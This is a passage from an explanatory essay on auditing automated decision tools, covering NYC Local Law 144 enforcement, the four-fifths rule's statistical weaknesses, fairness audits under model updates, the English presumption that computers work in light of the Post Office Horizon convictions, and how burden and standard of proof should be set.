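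The city's enforcement agency has the same difficulty. The state Comptroller audited its work in December 2025 and called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the agency had found one. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An agency that waits for complaints will miss many of these cases, because applicants who don't know that an employer used AI can't complain about it.

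Local Law 144 was still in force in spring 2026. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has committed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so readers often borrow one from the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The earliest known version of the rule is from California in 1972. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official reason for the figure, but they cite an account that it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Enforcement staff used the rule to decide which cases deserved a proper statistical test, because they couldn't then run one for every employer.

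Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths ratio in 1978 as a rule of thumb. Raghavan and Kim stress in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that it has never been the legal definition of discrimination. American courts have ruled against employers with ratios above 0.8 and for employers with ratios below it. Statistics are only the first step in such a case. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, but the other side can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs.

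Raghavan and Kim object that the ratio ignores sample size. If one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, both have a ratio of 0.67. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men. Even the first firm's result is weak evidence, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and hiring rates still at 30% and 20%, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

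The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the city's example, 70% of group A and 90% of group B pass unflagged, a ratio of 0.78, so the tool narrowly fails. If it flagged only 3% of group A and 1% of group B, the ratio would be 97/99, or 0.98, and the tool would pass easily, although it would still flag group A three times as often. This second tool would harm fewer people, so the higher ratio has some meaning, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether her group is flagged more often. An auditor who publishes both groups' flagging rates gives readers more information than either ratio does.

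Using the ratio as a target while building a tool causes further problems. The city could raise its ratio to 0.80 by flagging 25 more of group B's sound applications at random, which would help nobody in group A. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose test had no adverse impact didn't have to show that it predicted job performance, so employers had a reason to aim for the ratio and avoid the harder question of whether the test worked. Raghavan and Kim accept comparisons of selection rates to diagnose a problem afterwards. For audits during development, they recommend combining these comparisons with other tests, because developers have information that a court will lack later.

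### When the model changes after the audit

An audit under Local Law 144 is valid for a year, but a vendor may update its model every month. The published ratios would then describe a version no longer in use. A full audit can take months, so repeating one after every update is often impossible.

One solution is to forbid the owner from changing the model's decisions on the cases the auditor tested. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider this too strict because with enough test cases it prevents almost any real change. In their approach, the owner tells the auditor which kinds of model it might switch to, and the auditor looks for those that would keep the audited property unchanged. Their main example is the gap in selection rates, which for the city's tool is the 20-point gap in flagging rates.

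They define two guarantees. In weak auditing, the auditor has to find one permitted model whose gap is within a margin ε of the current model's, with an error probability of at most δ. In strong auditing, the auditor has to determine which permitted models match and which don't. The owner could then switch to any matching model without a new audit of the gap.

Both guarantees are possible if the list of permitted models is finite. A standard worst-case calculation gives an idea of the cost. To estimate the gap for each of k models to within ε, it is enough to test

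n = (2/ε²) × ln(4k/δ)

applications from each group. For a margin of 5 points and a 5% risk of error, this is about 3,500 applications per group for a single model, 7,200 for 100 models and 14,600 for a million. The cost rises slowly because the auditor can run every model on the same applications. Nobody has to check whether those applications are faulty, since the gap depends only on the flags.

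For an infinite family of models, the amount of data an audit needs depends on how flexible the family is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of applications for which the models can produce every possible combination of flags and passes. Ajarra and Basu introduce a related measure designed for gaps in selection rates. They prove that if the VC dimension is infinite, strong auditing is impossible and even weak auditing is not always possible. A vendor who reserves the right to replace the model with any other therefore can't expect a certificate to remain valid after the change.

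Even a strong guarantee covers only the property the auditor tested, in the population the auditor tested. A new model could flag 30% of group A and 10% of group B, as the old one did, but choose people at random within each group. The gap in flag rates would stay the same, but precision in group A would fall from 60% to 30%.

For small updates, the city can do a simpler check by running the old and new versions on the same 2,000 applications and counting the decisions that change. If 20 decisions change in each group of 1,000, each flagging rate can move by at most 2 points, so the gap must be between 16 and 24 points. Group A's false positive rate must be between 14.3% and 20%, because at most 20 of the decisions on its 700 sound applications can have changed. If 200 decisions change in each group, these limits are too wide to be useful and the city needs a new audit.

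### The presumption that computers work

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system had been working properly.

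The Post Office prosecuted many of the subpostmasters who ran its branches after its faulty accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. A law passed in May 2024 quashed the convictions.

Convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Better detection of theft could have caused this, but so could software that reported false losses, and the figures alone couldn't show which was responsible. Still, the Post Office had a strong reason to have someone trace a random sample of the losses by hand.

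A presumption can save time when few people doubt the fact presumed and those who do can challenge it. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, argues that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice if it is unrealistic or if nobody can realistically rebut it. Subpostmasters could see the balance on their screens but not the supplier's records of known errors. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Fuller disclosure might have prevented many of the convictions even under the existing rule, but the defence had to know what to ask for.

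Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. Her proposal, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment because she expected the government to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. The next changes to those rules, in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and include nothing on computer evidence.

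The first appeal over Capture, the system the Post Office used before Horizon, was then going to the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish complained in the same debate that the Post Office was opposing the appeal, according to Parallel Parliament. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the result.

The presumption is even less useful for a learned model. The city's tool can be "operating correctly" and still be wrong about four in ten of the people it flags, so proof that it was working properly on the day would do little to show that a particular applicant had done anything wrong. Probable Futures, in a submission to the government's call for evidence, argues that prosecutors should have to recognise the errors of such probabilistic systems as important evidence for the defence, and that developers and prosecutors should have to prove that a system is reliable.

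### Making the operator prove reliability

Some other countries require more proof from the side that relies on computer evidence. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot quoted a letter from the minister that compared several of them. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He added that criminal courts in these countries had not come to a standstill. His remark answers a concern of the Ministry of Justice. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry had noted that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow cases down.

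American federal courts have considered a rule for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. Under the draft of Rule 707 in the US Courts' *Jan 29 hearing schedule and testimony packet*, this evidence would have to meet the same requirements as expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules did not recommend adopting the rule and planned to study a revised version further, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). Utah has had its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence since 6 March, according to the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

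Who has to prove reliability matters most when there is little evidence. When the charity checked only 100 sound applications per group, its interval for the gap in false positive rates ran from −4 to 14 points, so it could neither prove nor rule out a breach of the city's promise to keep the gap within 5 points. If the charity has to prove a violation, it loses and the tool stays in use, but the city loses on the same data if it has to prove compliance. With so few cases, the city could almost never prove compliance, even if the tool had equal rates in both groups.

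The city can get more applications checked, and the charity mostly can't. This is a good reason to make the city prove compliance, because it will then collect the missing evidence. If the city wins whenever the data are inconclusive, it is better off not looking. But if a complaint without evidence were enough to trigger a full audit, anyone could easily delay the use of a good tool. The city also can never prove that its tool has no faults.

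American discrimination law divides the work of proving a claim between the two sides in a way the city could copy. The charity would first have to show that a fault was reasonably likely, using evidence such as a gap in flagging rates or several well-documented wrong flags. The city would then have to release the scores and have caseworkers recheck a random sample. If it refused, a court or regulator could presume that the evidence would have been unfavourable to the city.

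### How much proof to demand

How much proof to demand depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let F be the harm of acting against a sound tool and M the harm of leaving a faulty one in use. Acting does less harm on average if the probability of a fault exceeds F/(F + M). The same reasoning sets the threshold for a single flag.

Suppose that suspending a sound tool for a month does 30 units of harm (F), because payments arrive late and caseworkers also make mistakes, and that leaving a faulty tool in use for that month does 70 (M). The city should then suspend the tool if the probability of a fault is above 30%. It needs more evidence if caseworkers are known to be much less accurate than the tool, because F is then larger. If the tool can stop payments without anyone checking, M is larger and the city needs less evidence.

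A criminal conviction requires far stronger evidence. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. The city's flags are right 60% of the time, and "faulty" includes honest mistakes. The same flag could justify a phone call to ask for a missing receipt, because a mistaken call takes only a few minutes of the applicant's time.

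A single standard of proof for "the tool malfunctions" would therefore be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others. A regulator could order a recheck when the probability of a malfunction is 10% and a suspension when it is 30%, and still refuse to declare that the city had broken the law. People will disagree about F and M, particularly if one group bears most of one kind of harm. If they state their figures, they can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the harm.

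### When passing becomes the aim

Geiger and colleagues warn that people can pay more attention to "passing" an audit than to what happens afterwards. They distinguish audits that try to settle a factual question from audits that open a wider discussion about an institution. In the first kind, everyone is expected to drop their objections once the auditor certifies the system. They illustrate the problem with two statisticians' remark that a biased coin is hard to make, because a biased toss usually comes from the way someone throws it. An auditor who examines only the coin will pass it, and even one who also watches the thrower can't settle whether a coin toss is a fair way to make the decision.

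Gender Shades, the audit that led vendors to improve their face analysis software, is a good test of this criticism. It found that three commercial systems were least accurate for women with darker skin. Two years later, some of the same researchers retested those systems and found no significant differences in accuracy by sex or skin colour. The audit had succeeded by its own standard, but critics worried that more accurate software would also help police watch minority neighbourhoods. The researchers called their accuracy test a "low bar not to be caught tripping over".

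Narayanan makes a similar complaint about hiring software whose vendors advertise their bias audits without showing that the products work. The fault lies in what people infer from a passed audit, which proves much less than a failed one. But a measured failure is hard for a company to dismiss. Without the Gender Shades figures, the companies would have had little reason to admit a problem, and Geiger and colleagues credit the audit with lending weight to later calls for government agencies to stop using similar technology.

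The city might be less tempted to stop checking the tool after it passes an audit if it published the audit's limits next to the result and set a date for the next one. It could also record what happened to the people the tool wrongly flagged. Even if the tool passes because group A's false positive rate has fallen, applicants in that group still have a reason to complain if they wait six weeks for their money.
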